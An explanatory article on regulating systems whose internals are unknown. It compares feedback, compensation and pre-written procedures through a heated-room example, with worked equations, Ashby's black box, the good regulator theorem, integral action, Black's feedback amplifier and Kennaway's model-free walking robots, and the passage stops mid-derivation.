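# Regulating systems with unknown internals: feedback control compared with compensation and pre-written procedures

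## What does it mean to regulate a system whose insides are unknown?

Regulating means keeping a quantity near a desired value while other influences push it away. A thermostat regulates the temperature of a house, and a healthy body regulates its blood sugar. Control engineering is the design of regulating devices. Cybernetics, which took shape in the 1940s, is the search for principles of regulation that machines, animals and organisations share.

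People often regulate systems whose inner workings they understand poorly. Few drivers could explain how an engine works, and a doctor who adjusts a dose by watching a patient's blood pressure is treating a body that nobody fully understands. One approach is to study the system until its behaviour becomes predictable, then calculate the right action. Another is to measure the quantity that matters and counteract any deviation from its target. Very simple devices do this well without containing any description of the system they act on or of what disturbed it. People still disagree about how widely this approach works, partly because many cite a theorem as proof that every good regulator must be a model of what it regulates.

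### One heated room

A room has an electric heater that can give up to 3 kilowatts, and its occupant wants the air at 20 degrees Celsius. The room and its heater are the controlled system, or plant, which the controller acts on. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, counts the heating device as part of the plant because the designer's main task is to find the right signal to send it. The controller is whatever turns the heater up and down, whether a thermostat or the occupant's hand on a dial. The desired 20 degrees is the set point.

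The error is the set point minus the measured temperature, so with a set point of 20 degrees, a room at 18 degrees has an error of 2 and a room at 21 degrees has an error of minus 1. A disturbance is any influence other than the controller that moves the temperature, such as a cold night, an open window or a dozen guests. Gain is the output per unit of input. If every extra kilowatt leaves this room 10 degrees warmer once the temperature has settled, the room has a gain of 10 degrees per kilowatt. When it is 5 degrees outside, the heater must therefore supply 1.5 kilowatts to hold the room at 20. A controller that adds half a kilowatt for each degree of error has a gain of 0.5 kilowatts per degree.

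In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) suggests how a buyer could tell a good controller from a bad one, using two laboratory water baths as an example. The buyer exposes both baths to similar disturbances for a day, then chooses the one whose temperature record reveals less about what happened to it. By the same reasoning, an air conditioner is faulty if someone can tell from the air in the room that the day outside is getting hotter.

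### Three ways to keep it warm

Feedback means acting on the measured error. A thermostat switches the heater on when the air falls a little below 20 degrees and off when it rises a little above. On a 5-degree day, the heater runs about half the time. If somebody opens a window, each kilowatt of heating keeps the room only 7.5 degrees warmer than outside, instead of 10. The heater then runs two thirds of the time and the room stays near 20, although the thermostat doesn't detect the window. Ashby calls this error-controlled regulation. The controller can respond to a disturbance only after it has started to change the room's temperature. Similarly, a thermostatic water bath can't respond to a cold flask until the flask has started to cool the water.

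The thermostat still depends on several conditions continuing to hold. More heat must raise the thermometer's reading, the heater must be strong enough for the weather, and the reading must represent the temperature of the room as a whole. Pearson gives the example of a thermostat near a roaring fireplace, which reads a comfortable temperature while someone in the study sits in the cold.

Compensation means acting on a disturbance before it causes an error. For example, a heating controller could read a thermometer outside the house and set the heater's power in kilowatts to a tenth of the difference between 20 degrees and the outdoor temperature. When the outdoor temperature falls from 5 degrees to 0, the controller raises the power from 1.5 to 2 kilowatts at once, before the room has cooled. Engineers call this feedforward. Pearson describes it in power stations, where operators know the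 daily cycle of electricity demand and can signal the boiler controller before more steam is needed. Ashby's example is a mouse that reaches its hole before the cat's claws strike.

Compensation needs a reading or a forecast of the disturbance, and the room's gain, which is the 10 in the divisor, has to stay correct. In Pearson's chapter, a cruise control that never reads the speedometer gets the speed wrong by the same percentage as the designer's error in the car's gain. If someone opens the window in the compensated room, 1.5 kilowatts raises the temperature by 11.25 degrees instead of 15. The room settles at about 16 degrees and stays there, because nothing measures the indoor temperature. Guests, sunshine and any other disturbances the outdoor thermometer doesn't detect also have their full effect.

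A pre-written procedure needs even less equipment. In autumn, someone who expects days of about 5 degrees writes a timetable for 1.5 kilowatts of heating from six in the morning until ten at night. Running it requires only a clock. The timetable reflects what its author knew about the room and the climate when writing it, and it works as long as the days resemble those the author expected.

The temperatures below follow from the room's gain and the heater's limit. Each is where the room settles with the heating on and no other source of warmth.

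| Conditions | Feedback | Compensation for outdoor temperature | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 degrees outside, as expected | about 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0 degrees outside | about 20 | 20 | 15 |
| 5 degrees outside, window open | about 20 | about 16 | about 16 |
| 15 degrees below zero outside | 15 | 15 | 0 |

Settled temperatures make feedback look slightly better than it is, because they leave out the period when the room has already cooled and the thermostat has not yet made up the loss. On the coldest day, feedback and compensation reach the same temperature because both are running the heater at full power. A designer can combine methods, and Pearson's chapter advises engineers to use advance information about a disturbance wherever they can get it.

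Engineering vocabulary tends not to distinguish compensation from pre-written procedures. A controller that never measures the quantity it is meant to hold is called "open loop", a term that covers both compensation and the timetable. *Introduction to Control*, a Lund University lecture (Bernhardsson, 2020), groups feedforward and open-loop control together as making a plan and executing it. The difference still matters to the room's occupant, because a compensating controller responds to today's weather, while a timetable relies only on what its writer expected last autumn.

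### Where the words come from

The standard example of feedback is the governor that James Watt fitted to his steam engines in the late 1780s. The engines tended to slow down when a mill connected another loom. Weinberger (2025) explains the mechanism in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*. The engine turns a vertical spindle that carries two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward, and a linkage from the arms narrows the steam valve; when it slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens wider. Weinberger stresses that the speed still varies somewhat with the load. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell published a mathematical analysis of governors in 1868. In 1929 the physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word homeostasis for the way organisms hold quantities such as temperature and blood pressure nearly constant.

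In 1948 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, gave the study of control in machines and organisms a single name, "cybernetics", from the Greek for steersman. MIT Libraries (2011) quotes his remark that ships' steering engines were among the earliest and best developed feedback mechanisms. The name also honours Maxwell's article on governors, according to the passage printed in documenta's *cybernetics or control and communication in the animal and machine*; "governor" comes from the same Greek word through Latin. Ashby's more abstract textbook of 1956 treats cybernetics as the study of what a machine does, whatever it is made of, so the same terms can describe an automatic pilot and a reflex in the cerebellum. These mixed origins explain why the literature has two words for the same thing, with engineers usually writing "controller" and Ashby writing "regulator".

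### The black box

Ashby uses the black box, a system that an observer knows only by its inputs and outputs, to ask how much we can learn about a thing by studying only what it does. He traces the problem to electrical engineering. An engineer might have a sealed, secret bomb-sight that had gone wrong, and have to judge without opening it whether it was worth sending for repair. A psychologist studying a rat in a maze faces a similar problem, as does a child working out which way a door handle turns.

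An observer who cannot see inside a system works from a dated list of what went in and what came out. Ashby imagines an investigator studying a box that has fallen from a flying saucer. The investigator pushes a switch, and the box's hum doubles in pitch, then presses a button by accident, and the box becomes 20 degrees hotter. Everything the investigator can find out about the box comes from rearranging the list of these inputs and outputs. With no prior knowledge of the box, choosing inputs by throwing dice is as defensible as any other method.

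By rearranging the list, the observer can check whether the same state, combined with the same input, always leads to the same next state. If it does, the observer can draw up a table of the box's behaviour for the states and inputs on record and use it to predict. A person outside the heated room, with a dial for the heater and a display of the temperature, could work out in this way that the gain is 10 degrees per kilowatt, but not whether the walls were brick or timber.

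That ignorance remains however long the list grows. Ashby cites Claude Shannon's result that an unlimited number of different relay circuits can produce any given switching behaviour. He also compares a heavy wheel, driven through a spring and slowed by a trough of liquid, with an electrical circuit containing a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. With suitable values, the two give identical outputs for identical inputs, however many tests are run. Inputs and outputs therefore identify a mechanism only "up to an isomorphism", meaning that they show how it behaves but not which of the many mechanisms with that behaviour is in the box.

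In a preface added to *Cybernetics* (1948) in 1961, Wiener puts this to practical use. He feeds the same random electrical noise into a black box and a set of "white boxes", which are circuits built to a known plan. He averages the product of the black box's output and each white box's output to find how much weight to give that white box. The weighted set then behaves like the black box, though its internal structure may be vastly different. The method therefore produces a working substitute without revealing what is inside the original.

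Some states also cannot be tested repeatedly. An investigator who sets off an unfamiliar enemy mine learns something about it, but cannot return it to its earlier state and try again. Hidden variables cause a subtler difficulty. Suppose one wall of the heated room is thick stone. On two evenings the air temperature and heater setting are the same, but the room cools on the first and holds steady on the second, when the stone is still warm from the afternoon. An observer with a thermometer in the stone can predict both outcomes from present readings, while an observer without one can often predict them from how the heater ran during the day. Ashby notes that two such observers could disagree about whether the system has a "memory", and both would be right, because they are describing different sets of variables.

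He even says that all real objects are black boxes. Although a bicycle's parts are in plain view, nobody sees the forces between atoms that hold its metal together, and a child rides it knowing only that pressure on the pedals turns the wheels. On this account, not knowing the insides of a system is a matter of degree, and someone can still know a great deal about how it behaves. The table that a patient observer compiles is knowledge of this kind, but a thermostat works without such a table.

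### The designer's model, the controller's and the observer's

A model is a structure whose parts relate to each other as the corresponding parts of the thing modelled do, so that someone can use it to predict that thing. If three towns form an equilateral triangle, so do their dots on an accurate map, and a traveller can read the distances off the map. Ashby's definition is similar but looser. He counts something as a model even if it matches the original only after an observer has simplified both, so a tin mouse can model a living one if the observer ignores what it is made of. In an exercise, he asks to what degree the Rock of Gibraltar is a model of the brain. By his definition the answer has to be "to a very slight degree", since both at least persist through time. Requiring a model to be useful for prediction rules out such cases.

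People arguing about whether a controller "has a model" often confuse three different things, which the heated room helps to separate. The first is what the designer knows. Whoever installs the thermostat knows that heaters warm rooms, and has to choose a heater that can outpace the heat loss on the worst day of the year. Professional designers usually know much more. Antsaklis (2011) observes in *Fundamental Characteristics of Feedback Mechanisms* that control theory has concentrated on designing feedback controllers from a given model of the process, even though uncertainty about the process is the reason for using feedback.

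Opening a controller's case shows whether it contains a model, which is a separate question from what its designer knew. A simple thermostat contains a part that responds to temperature, a switch and a setting. None of these corresponds to the walls or the weather, and nobody could work out from them how warm the room would get on 2 kilowatts, so the thermostat is model-free. The compensating controller contains a tiny model. Its rule links outdoor temperature, heater power and indoor temperature in the way the room itself does, so a reader of the rule could predict that 2 kilowatts on a freezing day will give 20 degrees. The timetable's author needed some model of the room to write it, but the timetable itself contains only the resulting hours and settings.

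An observer studying a controller that varies the heat smoothly might write down that its output equals a constant times the error. This equation is the observer's model of the controller, and the controller holds no copy of it. The observer might also infer from the size of the constant what sort of room the designer had in mind, much as one can infer from a heavy coat that the tailor expected a cold winter, even though the coat contains no forecast. People who credit a simple controller with an "implicit" model often have this kind of inference in mind, and whether it counts as a model is disputed.

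The same dispute arose in cognitive science over Watt's governor. Weinberger recounts how the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that the governor contains no representation of the engine's speed, and offered it as an example of how minds might work without representations. The angle of the governor's arms rises and falls with the engine's speed, so it is at least a measurement. But a measurement of one quantity is far from a model of the engine, because nobody could calculate from the angle alone how much faster the engine would run if the steam valve were opened wider.

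## How does feedback correct a deviation whose cause it does not know?

Watt's governor narrows the steam valve whenever the engine runs too fast, whether because a weaver has stopped a loom or because the boiler pressure has risen. The correction depends only on the speed. Two equations show why responding only to the regulated quantity is enough to keep it near its set point, and how near it stays.

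### A room in two equations

The equations come from an exercise in Kennaway's *Without models*, an essay that the computer scientist Richard Kennaway posted on the forum LessWrong. The controller follows the rule

o = c(r − p)

where r is the set point, p is the measured temperature, c is the controller's gain and o is the heat it calls for. This is proportional control, because the output is proportional to the error. The room obeys

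dp/dt = k·o + d

where dp/dt is the rate at which the temperature changes, in degrees per minute. The constant k is the rate at which one unit of heat warms the room, and d is the rate at which everything else would change its temperature with the heater off. Cold walls, open windows, guests and sunshine all go into d. Neither k nor d appears in the controller's rule.

On a 5-degree day, the room in the previous section needed 1.5 kilowatts to stay at 20 degrees. We call that one unit of heat and set k to 0.1 and d to −0.1, so that one unit exactly balances the loss. We also set c to 5 units per degree and assume a bigger heater that never runs short of power. The room loses heat more slowly as it cools, but a fall of 0.2 degrees changes the loss by only about 1%, so we can treat d as constant.

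Suppose the room is at 20 degrees when the controller comes on. The error is zero, so the heater stays off and the room cools at 0.1 degrees per minute. At 19.9 degrees, the error is 0.1 and the heater supplies half a unit of heat, which halves the rate of cooling. At 19.8 degrees, the error is 0.2 and the heater supplies a full unit, which matches the heat loss, so the temperature stops falling.

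The algebra gives the same answer for any values. Write e for the error, r − p, and put the controller's rule into the room's equation:

de/dt = −kc·e − d

The error stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at e = −d/(kc). Here that is 0.1 divided by 0.5, or 0.2 degrees. If the error starts at some value e₀, its path is

e(t) = −d/(kc) + (e₀ + d/(kc))·exp(−kc·t)

so the gap between the error and its final value shrinks by the same proportion every minute. The time constant, 1/(kc), is how long the gap takes to shrink to 37% of its starting size. In this room it is 2 minutes. The temperature is about 19.87 degrees after two minutes and 19.83 after four, and after six it is within a hundredth of a degree of 19.8.

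A reader who solved the exercise in the comments on Kennaway's essay also worked out that if nothing disturbs the room and the set point rises at a steady rate m, the temperature lags it by m/(kc). If an occupant raises the set point by 0.1 degrees every minute, the room therefore stays 0.2 degrees behind.

### When the room changes

Suppose that half the heater's elements burn out, so that each unit the controller calls for delivers half as much heat. This halves k to 0.05, and the controller receives no signal that the elements have failed. The room cools by 0.2 degrees, until the error reaches 0.4 degrees. At that error, the controller calls for two units and gets the heat of one. The time constant doubles to 4 minutes.

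An open window has a smaller effect. It raises the heat loss by a third, so d becomes about −0.13 and the room settles 0.27 degrees below the set point. The compensating controller in the previous section, which read only the outdoor temperature, let the same window cool the room to about 16 degrees.

Real disturbances rarely stay constant, but a designer who knows how large they get can still limit the error. Suppose the loss varies between 0.05 and 0.15 degrees per minute, and k is again 0.1. Whenever the error is above 0.3 degrees, the heater adds more than 0.15 degrees per minute, which exceeds the largest loss, so the room warms. Whenever the error is below 0.1 degrees, the heater adds less than 0.05 degrees per minute, so the room cools. The error therefore ends up between 0.1 and 0.3 degrees, however irregularly the loss varies. More generally, if d always lies between −D and D, the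 error ends up no larger than D/(kc). The designer can calculate this limit without knowing the causes or timing of the disturbances.

A higher gain makes the error smaller. With c at 50 instead of 5, the room settles only 0.02 degrees low, and these equations set no upper limit on the gain. In practice, heaters and thermometers respond late, so too high a gain makes the temperature swing instead of settling. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, describe a sluggish process under proportional control. After a change in the set point, the output settles short of the new value by 50% of the change with a gain of 1, 33% with a gain of 2 and 17% with a gain of 5. At a gain of 8, the system becomes unstable.

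### Integral action

Proportional control leaves an error because the heater gives heat only when there is an error. One remedy is to add a fixed amount of heat to the controller's output. Operators of early industrial controllers did this by hand, adjusting what they called the reset value. In the heated room, one extra unit would bring the temperature back to 20 degrees, but only until the weather changed or part of the heater failed. Calculating the right amount in advance requires accurate values of k and d.

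Integral action finds the amount automatically. The controller keeps a running total of the error and adds heat in proportion to it:

o = c·e + g·(accumulated error)

The total grows while the room is too cold and shrinks while it is too warm. It is measured in degree-minutes, so ten minutes at 0.2 degrees too cold adds 2.

Åström and Murray give a short proof that this removes the steady error. Suppose that the output and the error have both settled. If the error had settled at a nonzero value, the running total of the error would still be changing, and so would the output, which contradicts the assumption. The proof holds even if the controlled system is nonlinear or changes over time, but it assumes that the system settles, which is a real restriction.

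The heated room does settle. With integral action, the equation for its error becomes

de/dt = −k(c·e + g·(accumulated error)) − d

Differentiating both sides removes d, because a constant has no rate of change:

d²e/dt² + kc·de/dt + kg·e = 0

This is also the equation of a weight on a spring with friction, where kg is the spring's stiffness and kc is the friction. Such a weight always comes to rest at zero if both numbers are positive. So if c and g are positive, the steady error is zero for any constant d and any positive k, as long as there is no delay in the measurement or the heating. If k were negative, meaning that the "heater" cooled the room, the error would grow.

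With g at 0.5, the room starts at 20 degrees, dips to 19.85 after about four minutes, and returns to within 0.01 degrees of 20 in under half an hour. If half the heater fails before the start, the room dips further, to 19.73 degrees, but still returns to 20. The running total ends at 2 degree-minutes with the healthy heater and 4 with the damaged one. In each case, this total sets the output to exactly the level that cancels the loss, although the controller never calculates k or d.

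Because the room itself accumulates heat, the proportional controller can bring it to exactly the requested temperature after a change of set point, provided d is zero. JuliaHub's *Integral action*, part of the documentation for a control-design program, shows that the controller needs an accumulating term of its own to completely cancel a constant disturbance that enters along with its output.

Integral action also works less well when a disturbance keeps growing. If the outdoor temperature falls by one degree every hour, the running total always lags slightly behind, although the resulting error in this room is only about 0.002 degrees.

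Engineers call the combination of proportional and integral terms PI control. Adding a derivative term, which depends on how fast the error is changing, makes it PID control. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in oil refining, chemicals and papermaking, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID control.

### Black's amplifier

Telephone engineers in the 1920s had a similar problem with amplifiers, whose gain they couldn't hold steady. A long-distance call passed through many amplifiers in a row, and small changes in gain, caused by changes in each one's battery voltage, added up to a large change over the whole line. Harold Black, an engineer in the Bell telephone system, invented a solution in 1927, according to ETHW's *Oral-History:Harold S. Black*. *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers* (Black, 1934) describes building an amplifier with far more gain than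 the line needs, then feeding part of the output back to the input to remove the excess.

In modern notation, A is the gain of the amplifier on its own and β is the fraction of the output that returns to be subtracted from the input. If x is the incoming signal and y is the output, then y = A(x − βy). Collecting the terms in y gives the gain of the whole arrangement:

y/x = A/(1 + Aβ)

Black's version has a minus sign in the denominator because he adds the returned signal instead of subtracting it. When Aβ is much larger than 1, the overall gain is almost exactly 1/β, and A hardly affects it. *The Concept of Feedback* differentiates the formula to show that a small percentage change in A changes the overall gain by a percentage that is 1 + Aβ times smaller.

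For example, let A be 10,000 and β be 0.01. The overall gain is 10,000 divided by 101, or about 99.0. If ageing valves cut A in half, the overall gain falls to about 98.0, a loss of only 1%. Black reports that raising the supply to the valves from 240 to 260 volts changed the gain of his feedback amplifier by less than 0.01 decibels, or about 0.1%, whereas the gain of a conventional amplifier of similar size would have varied by about 0.7 decibels, or 8%. He also reports highly satisfactory results from a field trial at Morristown, New Jersey, with seventy of the amplifiers connected one after another.

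The same factor explains the error in the heated room. With the heater off on a 5-degree day, the room would settle 15 degrees below its set point. The room's gain is 10 degrees per kilowatt, and a controller gain of 5 units per degree amounts to 7.5 kilowatts per degree. Their product, 75, takes the place of Aβ. Feedback therefore divides the 15 degrees by 1 + 75, leaving an error of about 0.2 degrees.

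MIT OpenCourseWare's *Properties and Modeling of Feedback Systems* warns beginners against treating feedback as almost magical, since it reduces sensitivity only by using up extra gain somewhere in the system. Black's amplifier needed about 40 decibels of gain (a factor of 100 in voltage) that the telephone line never used.

Feedback also does not protect against faults in the part that carries the output back, which in the room is the thermometer. Black found that a change in β passes almost undiminished into the overall gain, so the returned signal has to go through stable components. In one of Kennaway's exercises, a nearby candle keeps a thermostat 5 degrees warmer than the room. The thermostat switches the heating on at 20 degrees and off at 21, and it continues to cycle between those temperatures while the room cools to between 15 and 16. Stevens (2007), in *Control Systems in Engineering,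 Nature and Society*, states the general rule that nobody can control a process better than they can measure it.

### Kennaway's three claims

Kennaway uses examples like these to argue that a controller can work without a model of what it controls, knowledge of the disturbances, or predictions. He agrees that some controllers use models and predictions, but he rejects the belief that control requires them. He says almost everyone holds this belief when they first meet the subject.

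Kennaway's main example apart from the thermostat is a car's cruise control, which measures speed and adjusts the throttle. Åström and Murray give figures for a car travelling at 20 metres per second. With those figures, if the controller opens the throttle by half its full range for each metre per second of lost speed, the car settles about 1 metre per second below its set speed on a 4-degree climb. Integral action would remove this remaining error. The slope and the car's weight appear in the equation for the car but not in the rule for the throttle. A designer who knew the car chose the gain, but Kennaway argues that the gain is only a number in a rule for acting and doesn't describe anything.

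The controller also can't distinguish one cause of lost speed from another. In another exercise, Kennaway imagines a cruise control that fails to switch off when the driver brakes. As the driver gently presses the brake, the accelerator pedal sinks and the car keeps its speed. The controller counteracts the braking as it would any other disturbance, such as a headwind.

On a 4-degree descent, the same rule calls for negative throttle, which an engine can't supply, so the car runs faster than its set speed. The controller keeps applying the rule without detecting the failure.

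The claim about prediction needs qualifying for PID controllers, because Åström and Murray interpret derivative action as a forecast that extends the error's present trend in a straight line a short way into the future. They say that a PI controller, which lacks derivative action, makes no use of prediction. The forecast is crude, and many controllers work without it. In a survey they cite of more than 100 power-station units in Guangdong, China, 94.4% of the controllers were PI and only 3.7% were PID.

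### A robot made of simple controllers

A room and a car each have one quantity to control. In *Without models*, Kennaway describes a more ambitious example, a simulated walking robot whose six-legged version contains 44 proportional controllers and no model of anything except its own geometry. People who watch it go round a hill to reach a food particle tend to think it planned the route, although it has no information about the terrain ahead.

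*Control of a multi-legged robot based on hierarchical PCT* (Kennaway, 1999) describes an earlier version in detail. "PCT" stands for perceptual control theory, the psychologist William Powers's proposal that living things work by controlling what they perceive. The robot, Archy, has 24 feedback controllers for its posture. Eighteen each control how fast one leg joint turns. The other six control the body's height, forward and sideways position, heading, and tilt in two directions. These six act on the joints only by adjusting the set points of the joint controllers, through a fixed table of ones, zeros and minus ones. If the body is too low, for example, the table turns the height error into commands that swing all six shoulders downwards and open all six elbows.

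Many of Archy's joints receive commands from several body controllers, so correcting the height can upset the tilt. Archy does no calculation to separate these effects. Each controller counteracts interference from the others as it would any other disturbance. When Kennaway applied changing forces to the body, it barely moved. When he switched off the height controller while a force was pushing down, the robot dropped to the ground, and it rose to its old position when he switched the controller back on. It could also hold its posture with some legs disabled, though less well, as long as it had enough working legs to balance on.

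Archy's gait, by contrast, is a pre-written procedure in which it lifts, swings and lowers its legs in a fixed order. Moving the feet forward leaves the body behind the centre of its footprint, and the posture controllers then bring it forward. Uneven ground and rounding errors would make the path wander, so two more controllers sense the direction and distance of a landmark and determine when Archy turns, walks or stops. Archy crossed a small staircase without sensing it, because it lifted its feet high enough to clear the steps.

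Archy provides limited evidence because the robot existed only in simulation, and its feet moved instantly to their new positions during each step. Kennaway acknowledged that only a test on a physical robot could show whether the approach worked.

Barter and Yin (2021), in *Achieving natural behavior in a robot using neurally inspired hierarchical perceptual control*, built a physical four-legged robot on the same principle, with twelve joints and four layers of controllers. Each layer sets the targets for the one below. The robot kept its body level on a tipping platform and reached a series of targets across loose rocks, without training or an internal simulation of its movements' results. Its program contains the lengths of its leg segments, which it uses to calculate its body's position, and a rule that adjusts some gains to suit its posture. Its controllers also use derivative action.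 The robot therefore supports the claim that walking over rough ground needs no model of the ground, but it does use some stored information about its own body.

### What the examples prove

A single working thermostat refutes the claim that every controller must contain a model, at least if a model has to be useful for prediction. Some of Kennaway's readers preferred looser definitions, under which even a thermometer reading counts as a model, but the choice of definition doesn't affect whether the thermostat keeps the room warm. The robots add evidence that simple feedback can manage many interacting quantities at once, which is harder to infer from a thermostat.

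Designing a controller still takes some knowledge of the system. Someone had to work out that opening Archy's elbows raises its body, and the table of ones and minus ones depends on that being right. Kennaway guessed the initial gains from physical intuition, then adjusted them by trial and error. A commenter on *Without models* argued that a thermostat succeeds by following the stored results of its designer's reasoning. Kennaway replied that the designer's reasoning explains why the thermostat exists, while its mechanism explains how it works. Both can be right, but the commenter's point matters to an engineer facing an unfamiliar system, who still has to find a rule that works.

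The examples also don't show how often feedback alone is good enough, since Kennaway chose cases in which it is. He thinks it inescapable that everything a brain does consists of control systems, but he leaves it to experiments to determine how much those systems use models.

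## Is it better to act on the cause of a disturbance or on the error?

Compensation can counteract a cold night before the room starts to cool, while feedback has to wait for an error. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, call feedback "primitive and demonstrably inferior". They are right that feedback lets some error through, but compensation prevents that error only if the controller detects the disturbance and has accurate figures for its effect. A controller that relies on compensation alone also cannot correct its own mistakes.

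### The case for acting on the cause

Conant and Ashby illustrate their claim with a cow. A feedback centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. However, when ice-cold air is blown past the cow, a sensitive temperature recorder in its brain shows a rise with no fall before it. Nerves in the skin detect the cold air, and the body produces extra heat before the blood can cool. Conant and Ashby conclude that the feedback centre is only a reserve, and that higher animals have evolved towards acting on causes.

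The rise in temperature is also an error, however, because the cow has produced more heat than it needed to cancel the cold air. A mechanism that measures blood temperature can bring it back down, unlike one that responds only to cold skin.

Ashby's textbook gives other examples of getting information about a cause sooner. Some nerve fibres develop a sheath of myelin, which speeds up their signals to the brain. Merchants send word of a ship by cable instead of by messenger, so that the port can prepare for a perishable cargo.

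He also describes a case in which the body acts on the harmful effect itself. People who live at high altitude develop more red blood cells, as do people with certain heart diseases, because their tissues have been short of oxygen for a long time. One feedback mechanism therefore deals with two unrelated causes, whereas compensation would need a way to detect each of them.

### Why Ashby thought feedback must be imperfect

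A controller needs information about a disturbance to counteract it. With feedback, the controller gets this information only through the quantity it controls. Ashby points out that a successful controller blocks this channel. For example, the more constant it keeps a temperature, the less information the temperature carries about the weather. If the temperature never varied, the controller would have no information to act on, so feedback control can only partly succeed.

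Conant and Ashby put the same point in terms of entropy, which measures how unpredictable a quantity is and is zero if the quantity never varies. They say that feedback can't reduce the entropy of the outcomes to zero, and credit the proof to a 1969 paper by Conant. A controller that gets its information directly from the disturbance can, in principle, regulate perfectly.

Ashby's formal version uses a table in which each row is a disturbance, each column is a response and each cell is the outcome. The table below is for the heated room, with a heater that has three settings, and each outcome is the temperature at which the room settles.

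| Outdoor temperature | 1 kilowatt | 1.5 kilowatts | 2 kilowatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| 5 degrees | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 0 degrees | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| −5 degrees | 5 | 10 | 15 |

No temperature appears twice in a column, because at any fixed setting colder weather makes the room colder. Ashby then requires the response to depend only on the outcome. To hold the room at 20 degrees on both the 10-degree day and the 5-degree day, a controller of this kind would have to supply 1 kilowatt on the milder day and 1.5 on the colder one. But it responds only to the room's temperature, which would be the same on both days, so it must choose the same setting for both. The same reasoning rules out every other repeated outcome, so four kinds of weather must produce four different temperatures. Ashby concludes that feedback achieves no regulation under these rules.

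Thermostats do regulate, and part of the explanation is that Ashby's argument is about the number of different outcomes, not how far apart they are. The proportional controller from the previous section adds 5 units of heat per degree of error. If its heater has a smoothly variable output, the room settles at four different temperatures in the four kinds of weather in the table, as Ashby's argument requires, but all four are between 19.67 and 19.87 degrees. With the heater fixed at 1.5 kilowatts, they would range from 10 to 25 degrees.

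Ashby similarly concedes that outcomes often lie on a scale instead of being simply safe or fatal. A land animal, for example, passes through many degrees of dehydration before it dies of thirst. In such cases, the controller can use information from small errors to prevent large ones.

The table also allows only one response to each disturbance, and makes that response depend on an outcome it helps to determine. In a real room, the current temperature determines the heating over the next minute, which affects the temperature after that. A controller that responds repeatedly can also keep a running total of past errors. Integral action uses this total as well as the present error to set the heating, so it can supply different amounts of heat at the same temperature and bring the room back to exactly 20 degrees.

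In the previous section's example, the initial dip in temperature gave the controller information about the heat loss, and the running total of the error stored it. Once the room is back at 20 degrees, the thermometer provides no new information about the loss, but the controller needs none while the loss stays constant. If the weather changes, the temperature has to move away from 20 degrees again before the controller can respond.

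### The error that feedback cannot remove

Later mathematical work has made Ashby's argument more precise. In *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, Fang and Zhu (2020) calculate a minimum size for the error under any controller that uses present and past measurements, including controllers that learn. The minimum depends on the entropy of the present disturbance given all the earlier ones, which measures how unpredictable the disturbance remains even with a complete record of its past.

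Suppose the room's controller acts once a minute. Each minute, draughts change the temperature by a random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05 degrees and independent of earlier changes. For a linear system like this one, the formula gives a root-mean-square error of at least 0.05 degrees, because each new draught changes the temperature before the controller can respond. For a constant disturbance, the minimum is zero, because its past values determine its present value exactly. This agrees with the result for integral action.

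Martins, Dahleh and Doyle (2007), in *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information*, work out how much early warning can improve feedback control. Their controller uses feedback and also receives advance reports of the disturbance through a channel of limited capacity. They measure the entropy rate of what remains of the disturbance after the controller's action is added to it. The entropy rate is roughly how much new unpredictability this remainder contains per unit of time.

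Without the reports, no controller can make this rate lower than that of the original disturbance. Feedback can only spread the disturbance differently across frequencies, for example by weakening slow variations and strengthening some faster ones. With the reports, a controller can lower the rate by at most the rate at which they carry information about the disturbance.

These results support Conant and Ashby on an important point, since early information about a cause can achieve something that feedback cannot. But the quality of the information limits the benefit. Martins and colleagues note that a controller could cancel the disturbance completely if it received a full report of it, but sending that report would take a channel of infinite capacity. Their examples of early warning include sight and hearing, which have limited resolution and contain noise.

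### When compensation goes wrong

The previous section's equation for the room, dp/dt = k·o + d, also shows what happens when a compensating controller has the wrong information. As before, k is the warming effect of each unit of heat and d is the effect of everything else. The controller's output now follows the rule

o = −d̂/k̂

where the hats mark the controller's own figures. It works out d̂ from the outdoor thermometer, while k̂ is a number that the designer built in. Putting this rule into the room's equation gives

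dp/dt = d − (k/k̂)·d̂

If both figures are correct, the right-hand side is zero and the temperature stays constant. This is the perfect regulation that Conant and Ashby had in mind. If either figure is wrong, the temperature drifts, and it keeps drifting at the same rate however cold the room gets, because the room's temperature doesn't appear on the right-hand side.

On the 5-degree day, d is −0.1 degrees per minute and k is 0.1. Suppose half the heater's elements burn out, which halves k to 0.05, and nobody notices. The controller still calls for one unit of heat, but the heater delivers only half. That leaves a drift of −0.05 degrees per minute, so the room cools by 3 degrees an hour. With the same broken heater, the room cooled by only 0.4 degrees in total under proportional feedback control.

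Failing to measure a disturbance is worse. If the outdoor thermometer sticks at 20 degrees, the controller calculates that the room is losing no heat and leaves the heater off. The whole heat loss goes uncorrected, so the room cools by 6 degrees an hour. Any other heat loss of this size that the thermometer doesn't detect has the same effect.

A real room would not go on cooling at these rates, because it leaks less heat as it gets colder. With the broken heater, it would be about 2.5 degrees below the set point after an hour and would level off at 12.5 degrees. With the stuck thermometer, it would approach the outdoor temperature of 5 degrees. Some systems have no such limit. If a controller sets a water tank's inflow slightly below its constant outflow, the level falls until the tank is empty.

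The claim that feedback is "demonstrably inferior" therefore compares real feedback with compensation that has perfect information. It also depends on using entropy to measure success. By that measure, a room that stayed at exactly 12 degrees in all weathers would be better regulated than one that varied by a hundredth of a degree around 20, because its temperature would have zero entropy. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that a mathematician could construct cases in which entropy and the size of the error give different results, though they expect the two to be similar in general.

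### Using both

A controller can add the two methods together:

o = c·e − d̂/k̂

where e is the error and c is the feedback gain. The room then settles where

e = −(d − (k/k̂)·d̂)/(kc)

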